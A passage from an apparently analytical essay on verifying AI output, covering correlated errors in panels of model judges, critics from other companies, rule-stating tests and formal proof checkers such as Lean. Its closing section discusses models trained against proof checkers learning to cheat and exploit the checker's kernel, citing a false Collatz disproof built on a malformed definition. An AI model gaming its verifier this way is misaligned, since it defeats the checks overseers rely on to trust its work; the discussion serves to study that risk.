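independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would almost never be wrong together.

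Kohli's answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people on questions people often dispute, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements. But differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

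A majority vote can also discard right answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

### Choosing a tool that errs differently

Some evidence supports using a critic from another company to reduce shared errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models that check answers to medical questions about images. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after the study adjusted for how readily each model accepts errors in general. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that the more a checking model resembled the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted.

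However, whether two models come from the same company is a poor guide to how similar their errors are. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large judge from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. Adding a second stage improved accuracy by 10 points when its errors were least like the judge's, and by 3 points when they were most alike. The study compared only six arrangements, so this pattern is tentative.

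In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested second reviews on 30 pieces of work by a Claude model, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the model that wrote the work.

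A critic that shares a model with the generator can still be useful. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that a formal tool had proved vulnerable, and they recognized the vulnerability in 70. The experiment included no sound code, so it does not show how often they would raise false alarms. OpenAI's reviewer also catches many serious bugs in code by the same underlying model, although its recall on that code drops faster when the budget is small.

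Checking is more reliable when the tool has information that the generator did not use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an AI agent and its judge can agree because both rely on the same out-of-date source. Another judge reading that source would probably agree too, but a judge with a current source could find the mistake.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) describes a medical billing program that broke the official coding rule that the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, cannot be the main diagnosis. Four AI reviewers from three companies each checked the program five times, and none ever found the error. In another program, someone had swapped the fuel reserves required for jets and piston aircraft. Google's reviewer caught this every time, while Anthropic's described the swapped values as the official rule every time.

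Tests that stated the rules caught both errors and three others. The comparison is biased towards the tests, because Zietsman knew which bugs they had to catch. But it illustrates why a written rule can help where another opinion doesn't. A selector who finds the rule in the official guidelines can check a test against it without relying on what any model learned in training.

Ghanem makes a similar argument for using different kinds of tool. Conventional program analysers and proof checkers don't learn from the same data as the generator, so they can independently check for the types of flaw they cover. People can too, but someone who reads an AI verdict before forming their own view is no longer fully independent of it. None of these tools can determine what the program should do, which Ghanem leaves to people.

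### The bet on a false proof

Proof checkers do better on the four questions than any other tool, but specialists disagree about how far to trust them. In September 2026, two specialists bet $256 on whether a false AI-written proof in Lean would fool experts within a year. A qualifying proof must pass comparator, the tool that compares its theorem with a trusted copy. At least two experienced Lean programmers must then examine and discuss it, and the flaw must take people at least 48 hours to find. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

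The pessimist expects AI companies to train models heavily on Lean proofs, because a computer can grade them. Such training rewards whatever the checker accepts, and similar training has repeatedly produced models that cheat. If a model learned to exploit the checker's kernel this way, its errors would be far from independent of the checker's, because it would have learned to find the checker's weak points.

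The optimist also expects models to cheat and to find more bugs like those of July 2026, but thinks experts would catch a false proof quickly. A trick that fools the kernel tends to fail other kinds of checks. For example, the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture relied on a malformed definition, and writing that definition out as ordinary Lean code produces an error before it reaches the kernel. Suspicious commands are also fairly easy to search for. The optimist worries more about a trick buried in millions of lines of code, and admits to having thought less about wrong statements.

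In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Following the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, he describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who accepts only what the argument compels them to. Lean automates the skeptic's role, but a mathematician who sees only the result has not taken part in the dialogue.

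Friedman illustrates the difference with the claim that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice. Anyone who tries to picture a third crossing soon sees why there can't be one. By this standard, Friedman does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. A selector who only needs a theorem to be true can reasonably rely on a well-tested checker and a statement they have read, but a mathematician who wants to know why it is true still has to understand the proof.
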